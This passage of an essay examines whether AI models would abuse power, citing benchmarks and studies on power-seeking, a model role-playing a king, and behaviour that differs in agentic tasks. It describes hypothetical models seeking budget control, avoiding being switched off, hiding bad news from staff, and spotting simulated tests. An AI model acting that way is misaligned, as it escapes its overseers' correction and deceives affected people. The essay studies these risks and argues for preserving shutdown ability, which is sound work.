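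Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* likewise describes advanced systems that stay within limits and have little autonomy. All this is closer to a clerk's responsibility than a guardian's. A clerk must carry out a task and answer for it, but isn't asked to decide what would be good for the public. Giving a model this role reduces the risk that it will override people for their own good, but also makes its conduct depend heavily on whoever gives the orders.

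Both documents therefore raise the problem of the factory manager who feels entrusted by the owners and holds down wages for them. Anthropic distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as businesses and users, and other people whose interests it should consider. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But most people affected by a model's decisions, such as a tenant it turns down for a flat, don't choose the model or write its rules. Knowing that its developer wanted it to be wise is of little use to them. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that Anthropic's appeals to constitutions and virtue risk hiding who holds the power to shape AI behaviour.

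A related worry is that a model could be modest about its own power and still help an ambitious official escape scrutiny. *PowerBench* addresses this by measuring how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's nationality, the language of the request, who would be affected, and whether the user is a person or an AI agent.

### What abuse by people implies about AI

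If evolved drives cause most human abuse of power, a model should lack the original source of that abuse. It has no inherited wish to rank above others, so we might expect it to be less likely than a human boss to humiliate a subordinate for no gain.

A language model that doesn't want rank could still imitate people who do. A model that has read thousands of accounts of bullying managers can write a bullying manager's emails, and might do so if something in its situation resembles those accounts. A model could also seek power as a means to something else, which requires only a goal and the ability to plan. If its job were to cut a hospital's waiting times, it could do that more easily if it controlled the budget, and couldn't do it at all if somebody switched it off. Training could strengthen the habit of seeking power, because a model that often gets higher scores by taking control of more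 resources may keep doing so.

If learned meanings cause most abuse, it matters which meaning a model learns, and it could learn either, since its training text is full of both power as responsibility and power as entitlement. This is more hopeful in one respect, because a developer can change what a model reads much more easily than a government can change a culture. But a model that learns that power is a duty could also learn that the duty includes punishing people, deceiving them for their own good or favouring an inner circle. For example, a model that treats a company's staff as its responsibility might keep bad news from them so that they don't worry. To prevent abuse, developers would have to teach the model that power is a duty, whom the duty is owed to and what those people can refuse.

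If language models with power turn out to be greedy, this won't show that people learn greed from their culture. Models learn from text written by people, whose greed could come from their culture, inherited drives, or both.

### Would a model's sense of duty survive more power?

Models taught that power is a duty may learn only to say so. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that after standard safety training, their model behaved well in prompts that resembled a chat but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks on its own. In Borah's study, GPT-4o played a king and was fairly restrained until it could also control information, when its share of what the peasants left rose from 30% to 48%. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match their ideals.

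Greater ability could make this worse. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that models may behave worse once they think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written so negatively about superhuman AI. A model could learn to be a dutiful assistant but not a dutiful ruler if the stories it learned from show rulers only as tyrants.

The best reply is that training can cover more than polite conversation. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that text about good behaviour has effects that survive later training, so developers could include many accounts of AI systems that hold a lot of power and give it up when asked. Developers can also put copies of a model in charge of thousands of simulated companies and towns to see how it uses power, whereas voters usually can't see how a mayor will govern until she is in office.

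I think this reply is partly right, but simulations can't fully reproduce the most important situation, in which a model has power that nobody can take back. A capable model may also detect that a town is simulated. These limits are a reason to keep the ability to correct models and shut them down, as Anthropic and Microsoft propose, and to make sure it works even on a model that no longer treats its power as a duty.
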